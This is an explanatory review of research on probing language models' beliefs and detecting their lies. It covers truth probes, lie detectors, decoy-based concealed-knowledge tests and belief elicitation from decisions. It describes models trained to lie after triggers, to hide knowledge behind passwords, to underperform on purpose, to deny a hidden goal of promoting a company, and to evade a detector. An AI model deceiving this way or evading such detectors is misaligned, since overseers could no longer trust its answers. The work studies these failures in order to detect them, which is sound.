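In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built an experiment in which two such labels always coincide. The prompt tells a language model whether a secret bit is 0 or 1, and then someone asks for the bit's value. The model should give the true value to an ally and the opposite value to a rival. It replies with a letter, using a code that changes on every trial. Here is one trial in its ally and rival forms, where the secret bit is 1 and the code is L for 0 and K for 1.

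| Label | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| Secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Letter that expresses the prescribed answer | K | L |

The changing code prevents a probe from reading the answer off the letter. But on ally trials the secret bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so training a probe to read the bit uses exactly the same activations and labels as training it to read the prescribed answer. Both produce the same probe, and nothing in its training shows whether it reads the bit or the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

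Rival trials can tell the two readings apart, because there the labels are opposites. Against the secret bit, the probe ranks a pair of trials correctly if the one with bit 1 scores higher. Against the prescribed answer, it ranks the same pair correctly if the one with bit 0 scores higher. Every pair that is right by one label is wrong by the other, and a tie counts as half in both cases, so the two AUROCs add up to one:

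AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(secret bit).

Suppose two rival trials with bit 1 score 0.1 and 0.3, and two with bit 0 score 0.2 and 0.9. The trial with bit 1 scores higher in only one of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.25 for the secret bit and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

### A score of almost zero

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, to play this game by rewarding it for truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals. In three separate training runs, the model learned to lie to rivals on every trial. At the last of the model's 42 layers, a probe trained on ally trials and tested on rival trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit.

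A score of 0.006 means that the probe ranks the trials almost perfectly in reverse, and by the formula above its AUROC for the prescribed answer is 0.994. If the activations held no information about the bit, the score would be close to 0.5. Someone who assumed that the probe read the truth might still conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. Two 2026 studies of deceptive models reported AUROCs of about 0.37, which could be read the same way. Jayabahu claims that a score below chance does not by itself show that a model has stopped representing the truth, but does not claim that aliasing explains the earlier studies.

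Jayabahu then trained a probe on ally and rival trials together, labeling both with the secret bit. Its AUROC on the same rival trials was 1.000 in all three runs, so the activations still contained the bit.

Reversing the ally-trained probe would also have ranked the rival trials almost perfectly, but it would have ranked the ally trials backwards. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and −1 if they are opposite. Between the mixed and ally-trained probes, it was 0.53 to 0.59 at the last layer in four models trained on the task, so the mixed probe is not just a reversed copy of the ally-trained one.

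The mixed probe also could not fit its labels with a weighted sum of the prescribed answer and whether the person is an ally or a rival, because the bit equals the prescribed answer for an ally and the opposite of that answer for a rival. However, Jayabahu did not keep the mixed probe's scores on new ally trials, so the score of 1.000 covers only rivals.

The label argument does not predict whether a given probe will track the truth or the expected answer. In Gemma's earlier layers, probes trained on ally trials ranked the rival trials correctly, and they reversed only in later layers. After the same training, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave every rival the same answer whatever the bit was. Ally-trained probes on those models scored 0.815 and 0.969, well above chance. A probe might also track the answer the model is about to give. Gemma's results cannot separate that answer from the one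 the task prescribed, because the two matched on almost every trial.

### Two probes that agree on every ally trial

The same ambiguity can appear without special training. Jayabahu told Llama-3.1-8B to lie to rivals, wording the instruction 15 different ways, and for this test had it answer with the digit itself. To compare the wordings, Jayabahu trained a new probe for each and also trained one probe and reused it, always training on ally trials only.

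One wording told the model to lie on every rival request. The new probe for that wording and the reused probe both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same set of rival trials, the new probe's AUROC was 0.080 and the reused probe's was 0.986. Checking the probes on more ally trials would not have revealed this disagreement.

Across all wordings except the one the reused probe came from, new probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000, while the reused probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. Much of the spread in the new probes' scores came from retraining the probe, but a researcher who saw only those scores might think that some wordings made the model hide the truth.

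A reused probe can do worse than a new one. When Jayabahu applied a mixed probe from the original game to a version in which the model had to work out the bit, the probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282 on the reward-trained Gemma. New probes trained on that version reached 1.000. The reused probe's direction evidently did not represent truth in general, even across two very similar games.

### Information the model contains and information it uses

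Part of the mixed probe's improvement over the ally-trained probe could come from extra data, since it was trained on about 700 trials rather than about 350. Training it also required rival trials with correct labels, which developers may not have for a model they have not yet caught lying.

A more serious problem is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may only be reading a copy of the prompt's text. To test this, Jayabahu hid the bit behind a comparison. For example, the prompt might list 74 items in queue P and 21 in queue Q, and define the bit as 1 if P has fewer items than Q. The bit is then 0, but the prompt doesn't state that value.

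In Gemma, a mixed probe could read a bit stated in the prompt by layer 4. When the model had to infer the bit, the probe did no better than chance up to layer 16, then rose to 1.000 in later layers. This is good evidence that the probe was not just detecting a word from the prompt. But Gemma was following instructions to deceive in this test, and did so unreliably. In one run it lied to rivals only 54.5% of the time and gave allies the right answer 73.3% of the time. Three attempts to train models to deceive about an inferred bit failed, so the main result is still based on bits stated in the prompt.

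Even if the model has computed the bit that a probe reads, it may not act on it. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who predicts stock prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The predictions are accurate and the information comes entirely from the uncle, but they are not his beliefs, because he buys stocks according to his mistaken views.

A small example of unused information comes from networks that learn to close brackets in the right order. After "( [", the next closing bracket must be "]", so the network needs to track which bracket opened most recently. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could read this, as well as how deeply the brackets were nested and how far apart they were in the nested structure. Removing the directions for depth and distance hardly affected the network's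 performance, but cutting off its access to the most recent open bracket made performance collapse.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap for a true/false probe on a version of Gemma-2-9B. The experimenters used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features. The features that mattered most to the probe had an overlap of only about 12% with those that mattered most to the model's answers. Removing features that mattered to both changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

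Jayabahu looked for such effects by adding each probe's direction to the activations while the model answered a rival. On the reward-trained Gemma, adding the mixed probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. On a Gemma that had only been instructed to lie, Jayabahu varied the strength and sign of the added direction and counted truthful answers on trials where the bit was 1. The share of truthful answers ranged from 36.5% to 52.4% with the mixed probe's direction and from 16.1% to 92.9% with the ally-trained probe's. The mixed probe read the truth better, but its direction had less influence on the answers.

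This pattern would make sense if the ally-trained probe had found something closer to the model's answer. But applying the same push on every trial could also favor the answer "1", which is truthful whenever the bit is 1. The Othello experiment gave clearer evidence of belief, because the network's moves changed to fit the altered board. Jayabahu also tried removing the bit from the activations, but new probes could still recover some of it. The model's unchanged behavior therefore does not show that it ignores the bit.

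### Making the labels disagree

Researchers should train and test a probe on examples in which the truth differs from anything else the probe might be reading. The mixed trials do this for the prescribed answer, and the changing code does it for the letter. Jayabahu cites a 2024 study by Lennart Bürger and colleagues that did the same for negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements did not distinguish truth from whether a statement was negated, and adding negated statements separated the two.

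Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, applied the rule to ordinary questions. Lu asked language models questions about mathematics and movies, then asked whether they believed their own answers. Models usually endorse their correct answers, so a probe that separates right answers from wrong ones could be detecting either correctness or endorsement. Lu therefore looked at the exceptions, where a model might say that 14 × 14 is 197 and endorse this answer, or give a correct answer and then reject it.

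A probe for correctness should score correct answers that the model rejected above wrong answers that it endorsed. Lu trained probes on correctness in one subject and tested them on these two kinds of answers in the other, with four models. In all eight comparisons, the probes scored the endorsed wrong answers higher, so they followed the model's judgment of its answer rather than the facts.

This is a failure for a developer who wants to catch factual errors, but it is more encouraging for one who wants to know what a model believes, because a probe for beliefs should detect false beliefs as well as true ones. But Lu measured the models' judgment by asking them, which works only if they answer honestly. The exceptions also came only from questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and on which it was confident in its judgment.

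The rule can exclude only alternatives that someone has thought of. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) mentions two more: a truth probe may track how coherent a statement is or how likely someone is to write it. Separating lies from honest mistakes also calls for controls that match the wrong answers. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) concludes from tests of four detectors that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

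Some alternatives are also very hard to exclude, even once named. To separate the truth from what people believe, researchers need examples in which people are wrong and the labels are right. They can take some from past errors that people have since corrected, but they have no such examples for errors that nobody has noticed yet, which are the cases where developers most want a truth probe.

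## Telling a lie from an honest mistake when the answers match

A model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia may believe it, or it may know that the capital is Canberra and aim to mislead whoever asked. Checking the answer against the facts can't distinguish these cases, because the answer is false in both. A detector trained to separate false answers from true ones may also fail to distinguish them, because it may have learned to detect errors rather than lies. To tell the two apart, researchers have to compare lies with mistakes that produce the same answer.

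### Two models with the same wrong answers

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) compares two copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The first learned to answer simple questions correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger word, and wrongly when it did. The second, the "naive liar", learned only wrong answers. If the prompt asks for Australia's capital and includes the trigger, both might answer Sydney, but without the trigger the first copy answers Canberra. Nyoma reasons that, since both copies are equally wrong when the trigger is present, any internal difference between them must come from a conflict between the correct answer the first copy learned and the wrong answer it gives.

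To look for this conflict, Nyoma measured how widely the activations spread. At each layer, every token (a word or part of a word) in the text has its own list of activations. Together these lists form a matrix, and its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … measure how strongly the matrix extends in each of its main directions, starting with the largest. The residual rank is the share that remains after the top eight:

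residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …), with the second sum taken over all singular values.

Nyoma averaged it over all layers, using questions left out of the training data.

| Model | Honest answer | Lie after the trigger | Naive liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.076 | 0.165 | 0.077 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.082 | 0.178 | 0.078 |

The lies scored more than twice as high as the naive liar's answers. But only the lying prompts contained the trigger word, and longer prompts tend to have a higher residual rank. A ten-token prompt has at most ten singular values. If they were all equal, its residual rank would be 1 − 8/10 = 0.20, and an eleventh token would raise it to 1 − 8/11 = 0.27, whatever the model believed. Real singular values are far from equal, but an extra word could still matter in a short question. A fairer test would put the trigger word in the naive liar's prompts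 too.

Nyoma controlled for length in a separate test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer model that lied because a role-play prompt told it to. Padding the honest prompts with filler raised their average from 0.160 to 0.179, still well below the 0.238 average for lies, and the lie scored higher on all 20 facts. Length alone doesn't explain the gap in that model. But the test compared lies with correct answers, so it no longer controlled for whether the answer was wrong.

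It is also unclear whether the naive liar lacks the knowledge that Canberra is Australia's capital. GPT-2 had learned from a large amount of text before Nyoma trained either copy. Training the naive liar to answer "Sydney" may have erased this knowledge or only changed its answer. Nyoma asserts that the naive liar has no internal truth, but did not test this. If the knowledge survived, both models in the comparison have it and still give a wrong answer.

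Questions that a model gets wrong without being told to lie are a better source of honest mistakes. On Phi-3-mini, the average residual rank was 0.117 for correct answers, 0.198 for these mistakes and 0.300 for instructed lies, and the three groups did not overlap. On Qwen2.5-7B the gaps were smaller (0.198, 0.227 and 0.279). On Qwen2.5-1.5B, mistakes also scored higher than correct answers, so there the measure partly reflects the model's uncertainty. The lies in these tests again followed a role-play instruction, which could account for some of the difference.

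Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, compared replies with exactly the same wording. Their data include 190 cases in which Llama-3.3-70B replied "I do not know the answer." In 78 of them, other tests had shown that it did know. To find a "knowledge direction", they took 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places, added the same scripted denial after each, and calculated the difference between the average activations for the two sets. This direction separated lies from honest denials on two of four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. Directions built by having models play deceptive and honest characters mostly reflected the wording of the reply instead.

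This comparison is stricter than Nyoma's, and its results are much less consistent. But the lies and the honest denials were still answers to different questions, so the topic could have helped to separate them.

### Recognizing the right answer among decoys

The concealed information test is a police method for finding out what a suspect knows without relying on what the suspect says. In a theft case, an examiner names the stolen item along with several plausible alternatives and measures the suspect's bodily response to each. A person who knows what was stolen should respond most strongly to the real item, while someone who doesn't know has no reason to.

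Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapts this to multiple-choice questions. Let x_j be the activations at the last token of option j. For each question that the model is known to answer correctly, Dingeto subtracts the average x of the wrong options from the x of the correct one. Averaging these differences over many questions gives a direction w. On a new question, each option gets the score

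r_j = x_j · w,

and the highest score marks the option the model appears to recognize as correct.

Suppose the options are Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, and the model answers Sydney. Dingeto's measure of concealment is the highest score among the four options minus the score of the option the model chose.

| What the model believes | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | Highest minus chosen |
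|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital is Canberra | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Nothing definite | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| The capital is Sydney | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

Only the lie should give a large difference. The numbers are invented. Dingeto's experiments mainly compare the top two rows and do not separately test confident false beliefs like the one in the bottom row.

In experiments on eight models told to answer against their knowledge, the method identified the correct option with accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87. On questions the models did not know, it scored 0.28 to 0.40, where chance is 0.25. As a control, Dingeto fitted w on honest answers and tested it on concealed ones. This guards against confusing the true answer with the one the model gives when each perfectly predicts the other. Under this control, a probe for yes/no questions fell from 0.985 to chance, but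 the decoy-based method still worked.

The recognized option also partly influences what the model does. Adding w to the activations of a wrong option made Gemma-2-9B choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions.

The method also found the right answer in models trained to hide what they know. Its accuracy was 0.93 on a model that performs well only when given a password. After unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove knowledge, its accuracy on the removed topics fell from 0.85 to 0.39 on Gemma-2-9B, close to the 0.35 for questions whose answers the model had never known. Nyoma's naive liar would need to pass a similar test to be a convincing control. Even then, a low score would not prove that the knowledge was gone, since other researchers have restored some unlearned knowledge with light retraining. Dingeto adds that the method cannot distinguish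 erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had.

Detecting individual lies was harder. Dingeto counted a question as known only if the model had answered it correctly with the options in every rotation. A model guessing among four options would do this once in 256 times. The AUROC for separating concealed answers from unknown ones was 0.72 on a model Dingeto had trained to underperform, and 0.89 on the model with the password. Detectors that used only the models' outputs scored 0.65 and 0.85, so reading the activations helped only slightly. The method failed completely on another model, which Dingeto had trained to evade it. That model's score on questions it could still answer fell to the level for unknown questions.

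A large difference between the recognized and the chosen option is evidence that the model knows more than its answers show, but it does not explain the difference. The model with the password may want to hide its ability, or it may just have learned to produce wrong answers whenever the password is missing.

### Establishing the belief before applying pressure

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, set intent aside and look for "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes are false. They trained probes on about 163,000 conversations, mostly ones where the text itself shows whether a statement is false. They tested the probes on "introspective" falsehoods, which nobody can recognize without knowing what the model believes.

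In one of these tests, the researchers first asked a multiple-choice question without any pressure and kept it only if the model chose the same option in all 10 runs. They then added a hint that the answer key marked a different option as correct. For example, Qwen3.5-397B always chose C for a question about the Paleolithic. When the hint named D, it argued for D without mentioning the key in its answer. For comparison, the researchers also collected answers in which the hint named C and the model chose C.

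Hollinsworth and colleagues used the probe to test the answer about the Paleolithic indirectly. They added the question "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". "Yes" is true if the hint agreed with the model's original answer and false if the hint changed it. They removed the model's written reasoning before running the probe on the conversation.

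On all but the two weakest models, the most flexible probe caught between 53% and 97% of the false replies while flagging at most 7% of the true ones. On the two weakest, it also flagged many honest replies. From Qwen3.5-9B up, comparing how likely the model was to reply "Yes" or "No" worked about as well as the probe, so detecting these lies did not require access to the activations.

The hint may have changed the model's belief as well as its answer, because an answer key is evidence. Suppose a model gives C a probability of 0.9 and D a probability of 0.05, with the remaining 0.05 split between A and B. Suppose it also thinks that answer keys are right 95% of the time, and that a wrong key is equally likely to name any of the three wrong options. By Bayes' rule, a key that says D raises D to

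(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05/3) = 0.75.

This model would honestly answer D, although it had chosen C in every neutral run.

In the Paleolithic example, the model's reasoning suggests that its belief did not change, or changed only partly. It called C "a very strong candidate" for the real archaeological answer, then decided that it had to argue for D. But it also wrote that it should accept the key "as true for the purpose of the exercise", which sounds more like playing along than lying or changing its belief.

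The added question avoids part of this problem. Even if the key persuaded the model, the model would be wrong to say that it would have given the same answer without the key. But the question tests the model's belief about the key's influence rather than about the Paleolithic, so the probe's success does not show that it can tell a lie about the original question from a sincere change of mind. If the model did not notice that the key had influenced it, even the false "Yes" would be an honest mistake.

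Another test used political questions on which models developed in China sometimes give false answers. On all but the smallest model, the probes separated false answers from true ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. Another AI model labeled the answers by judging whether they were accurate, so the labels don't establish that the false answers were dishonest.

The most convincing test compares the same denial in two settings. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional company called Bird Labs when the system prompt marked the user as an enterprise customer, and to behave normally with free users. The model denied having this goal to both groups. At a threshold that flags about 2% of honest answers, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to free users. The two kinds of conversation differed in one line of the prompt, and the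 probe's output tracked whether the goal was active.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested seven models with other hidden behaviors. The probe did worst on a model trained to answer math questions wrongly in English and deny it, with an AUROC of 0.63. They suggest that this model may not believe it has the habit when someone just asks about it. When they placed an example of the behavior earlier in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. The example may have made the model aware of its habit, turning an honest denial into a lie. But it also put evidence against the denial into the text, making the conversation more like those the probe was trained on. We can't tell from the improvement alone which explanation is right, and we can't treat the probe's failure as evidence that the model lacked the belief without assuming that the probe works.

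### Why reliable examples are scarce

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this problem affects the whole field. The evidence that a detector works is only as good as the examples used to test it, and someone has to label those examples as deceptive or honest. Like Davidson, they note that knowing any two of belief, desire and action helps predict the third. Observers can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they have a good idea of what it wants, such as food or safety, but with a language model they are unsure of both its beliefs and its goals.

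A model's beliefs are hard to establish partly because prompts can change them. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another developer. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen and was hard to talk out of it, but telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. The researchers conclude that the original prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. Someone who had established Gemini's identity in a neutral setting would label its claim to be Qwen a lie, although it might be an honest mistake.

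A model can also state a known falsehood without aiming to deceive. In another of their examples, a user asked Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses, said the right answer would help to build a biological weapon, and demanded a single-letter reply. Gemma gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. It seems to have known the answer was wrong, but it would not have added the explanation if it had wanted the user to believe that answer.

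Researchers who look for known falsehoods, as Hollinsworth and colleagues do, don't need to establish the model's goal, but they still need to establish what it believes. Training a model to lie doesn't guarantee that its wrong answers are lies either. Smith and colleagues point out that a model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger, like Nyoma's, may have learned a reflex, or may have come to treat the trigger as changing which answer is right. They argue that researchers lack the examples to find out whether detectors work on real strategic deception, but they do not claim that the detectors will fail.

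Cooney examined seven families of existing models trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. To get better examples, Cooney trained 13 models to state a hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. Cooney discarded any conversation in which the reasoning did not show the belief. Most detectors did much worse on these lies than on lies that models were prompted to tell. The table gives the detectors' median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Random guessing would score 0.5.

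| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that reads the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe that reads the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier based on replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

An AI judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney had kept only lies that the reasoning revealed. As Cooney points out, verifying a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so any set of verified lies leaves out those that nobody can yet detect. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe did better, reaching a median AUROC of 0.94 on seven of these models, compared with 0.75 for Cooney's best probe. But their results have the same limitation, because they also kept only lies that a monitor could recognize from the reasoning.

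Even a reliable lie detector would not catch every dangerous model. Haralambiev found in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) that deception probes can miss a model that sincerely endorses its harmful conduct.

Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that act as well as talk, because an action can contradict a statement. One of Cooney's models, trained to believe that the user is a woman, denied knowing the user's gender. But when the user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, it wrote "je suis allée", the form a woman would use. In 78% of new situations like this one, the versions built on Qwen 3.6 27B assumed the gender they had been trained to believe. This is good evidence of a belief, because the assumed gender guides choices that nobody had asked the model to explain. It does not show whether the model denies the belief to mislead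 or because training made the denial a habit.

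## Inferring one degree of belief from many answers

A French verb form can show whether a model believes its user is a woman, but many decisions depend on how probable the model thinks something is. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) gives the example of a medical model that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. The model may be overconfident in its diagnosis, or it may want to spare the patient the trouble of answering.

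In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) try to measure degrees of belief by asking a model many questions about the same case. If the model acts on a stable degree of belief, one hidden number should predict all of its answers.

### Sixteen questions about one case

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, using 500 cases of each of three kinds. In one case of the first kind, the model considers whether a 70-year-old man without diabetes or high blood pressure has chronic kidney disease. In the second kind, the model reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and considers whether a particular player is one. In the third, it reads about a survey experiment and considers which of two conditions produced the higher average response.

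For each case, they gave the model 16 prompts. Three ask how likely the man is to have the disease, and one simply asks whether to screen him. The other 12 also ask for a decision, but state what is at stake in one of three ways:

- screen him if the probability of disease is at least one third;
- failing to screen a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one;
- a bet wins 2 points if he has the disease and loses 1 point if he does not.

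These three prompts should all lead to the same choice. Let p be the model's probability that the man is sick. If a missed case is a loss of 2 and a false alarm is a loss of 1, the expected loss is 2p without screening and 1 − p with it. Screening is better when 2p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/3. The bet has an expected gain of 2p − (1 − p), which is positive under the same condition. If we replace the 2 with r, the threshold becomes 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder used four values of r.

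| Instructed threshold | Cost of a missed case, if a false alarm costs 1 | Points won, if a lost bet costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 |
| 20% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 5% | 19 | 19 |

The man's profile is the same in every prompt, so the model's belief about him should be too. In the umbrella example, the observer could vary how inconvenient the umbrella was to carry but did not know how much Ana minded getting wet. Here the instruction sets both stakes, so the point at which the model changes its answer reveals its belief. If it accepts the bet when it can win 9 or 19 points but declines when it can win only 2 or 4, then p is between 10% and 20%.

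### One number behind the answers

A model's answers vary from run to run, so Smolin and Wilder treat each one as a noisy sign of a hidden number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief. They assume that the answers are independent given z, so that someone who knew z would learn nothing more about one answer from seeing another. For decision j, the probability of answering "yes" satisfies

ln[Pr(yes) / Pr(no)] = α_j + β_j × ln[z / (1 − z)], with β_j above zero.

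A higher z therefore always makes "yes" more likely, and a larger β_j makes the change from "no" to "yes" more abrupt. The fitted threshold is the value of z at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Smolin and Wilder set the scale of z by assuming that the model's stated probability equals z on average.

Suppose z is either 0.2 or 0.5 for some patient, and the two are equally likely at first. Suppose also that β is 2 and the model follows its instructions, so the fitted threshold for all three prompts with r = 2 is one third. The formula then gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 if z is 0.2, and 0.8 if z is 0.5. If the model says "yes" to the prompts about the threshold and the cost of a missed case, the probability that z is 0.5 rises to

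0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94.

The predicted chance that it will accept the bet is then 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2, or about 0.76.

The restrictions on the formula matter because a single number could encode any pattern of answers if the curves relating z to the answers could take any shape. When Smolin and Wilder allowed more flexible rising curves or added a second hidden number, the predictions did not noticeably improve.

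### How well it predicts

Smolin and Wilder fitted the curves on some cases and tested them on others. For each test case, they inferred z from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about probability. They scored the predictions by concordance, which works like AUROC but also covers answers with more than two possible values. For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower.

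A harder test was to predict answers to a kind of question that the fitting had left out. Smolin and Wilder replaced the separate α_j and β_j with a single α and β for all the prompts with stated stakes, and used the instructed threshold t:

ln[Pr(yes) / Pr(no)] = α + β × {ln[z / (1 − z)] − ln[t / (1 − t)]}.

They could then fit the formula on, say, thresholds and costs in medicine and Werewolf, and use it to predict bets about survey experiments. For the most capable models, the AUROC stayed close to 1 and the predictions still accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. For weaker models, the predictions were much worse than before. This is good evidence that the strongest models take the stated stakes into account, since the formula would predict poorly if these models ignored t.

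Smolin and Wilder plot the fitted thresholds of three models. GPT-5.6 Terra's were closest to the instructed values, followed by Qwen3 32B's and then those of the small Gemma 3 4B. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another framing. So a model may say that an event has a 60% probability and still decline a bet on it at 2:1, although the expected gain is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 = 0.8 points. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model may still have a degree of belief that guides its choices, but may not convert it into numbers consistently.

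For the best models, asking once for a probability was nearly as useful as asking all the other questions. The stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance, measured as concordance above chance. It was a much poorer summary for weak models.

### Beliefs that change during reasoning

A model that reasons in writing before it answers can reach different conclusions on different runs. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, without asking for a number. They then asked for the probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in a model's answers about a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

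A second experiment used all 16 prompts after each piece of reasoning. Answers generally predicted each other better, sometimes much better, when they followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning about the same case. But answers that followed different reasoning still usually predicted each other to some extent, so a model's beliefs are partly shared across conversations and partly formed within each one.

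Lie detection tests such as the MASK benchmark establish a model's belief in one conversation and look for a contradiction in another. But the contradictory answer could be honest if the model reasoned its way to a different conclusion the second time.

### When the model does not adopt the stated payoffs

Inferring a belief from these decisions requires knowing the payoffs the model acts on, which may differ from those in the prompt. Suppose one model believes the probability of disease is 20% and reports 20%, but weighs a missed case twice as heavily as the prompt specifies. When the prompt sets the penalty for a missed case at 2, this model acts as if it were 4, so its threshold is 20% instead of 33%. A second model uses the stated penalty and believes the probability is 33%, but reports 20%. Both models are exactly at their thresholds. If the second model always halves the odds when it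 reports them, the two will give the same answers at every stated penalty.

The other framings can help distinguish understating the probability from a special concern about missed patients. Understating it should shift the fitted threshold by the same amount in log odds in all three framings, while a concern about missed patients need not affect a bet for points. So if weaker models hold the same belief across equivalent prompts, misreporting alone cannot explain why they treat those prompts differently. Smolin and Wilder mention risk aversion as a possible reason for the higher thresholds in bets.

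A model that acts at the instructed threshold may still be misreporting its belief and departing from the instruction. For example, a model that believed 20%, weighted missed cases twice as heavily as instructed, and reported 33% would appear to follow the instruction perfectly. The rescaling result applies here too, but the misleading report hides it.

Other experiments suggest that models often fail to adopt stated payoffs at all. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer a question or decline. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points and declining earned nothing. A model should answer when it thinks its answer has at least a λ/(1 + λ) chance of being right, which is 9% for a penalty of 0.1 and 99% for a penalty of 100. Yet the models they tested, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, hardly changed their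 behavior or their reported confidence across this range.

On a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini reported an average confidence of 67%. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 10 or more, a model should have answered only if its confidence was at least 91%, but only 26% of GPT-5-mini's decisions matched what its stated confidence implied. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's real confidence might fit its decisions better than the confidence it states. So GPT-5-mini may have ignored the penalty or been surer of its answers than it said.

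Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried to separate these explanations by showing the model one of its own answers with a probability that it was correct, then asking whether to submit it or decline. Declining earned t points, submitting a correct answer earned 1, and submitting a wrong answer earned 0, so the model should submit only when the given probability exceeds t. At 70%, for example, it should submit if t is 0.5 and decline if t is 0.9. Twelve versions of four small open models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring t and 1 means following the rule exactly. If the models accepted the probability they were given, they failed because of how they used the payoffs, not because of what they believed about their answers.

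Moon also shows how easily one could mistake a response to wording for a response to payoffs. When t was 0.75, adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. But with that line included, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point. Someone who saw only the 91% figure might conclude that the models were weighing the risk of a mistake.

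A model's confidence can still affect its decisions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that stated confidence helped predict when each of four models would decline to answer, even after allowing for a separate, calibrated measure of confidence. A model may therefore decline the questions it is least sure about and still ignore how bad a mistake would be.

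Smolin and Wilder may have gotten more favorable results because they tested stronger models on a different task. They asked about a patient or a player, while Moon, like Wang and colleagues, asked whether the model should answer at all. Training may have given models a strong habit of answering. If so, a model's adopting stated payoffs in kidney screening is weak evidence that it will adopt them where it has a habit or goal of its own.

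### Testing a stated belief without knowing the payoffs

Yamin and colleagues consider it hard to justify assuming any particular utility function for a language model, so they designed tests that don't need one. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it in only some of them. If the diagnosed patients are sick more often than the others, the model's decisions must use information that the stated 20% leaves out. This holds whatever the model's payoffs, because if 20% were its full belief about every patient, its decisions could not separate the sick from the healthy.

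The other test is whether the model's choices shift consistently toward diagnosis as its stated probability rises. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model's answers pass both tests, they could have come from an approximately rational agent that really held the stated beliefs.

The experiments covered four medical tasks with GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In all 16 combinations of task and model, the decisions contained information that the stated probabilities lacked, though usually only a little for the stronger models. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 5% for GPT-5 at high effort and 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

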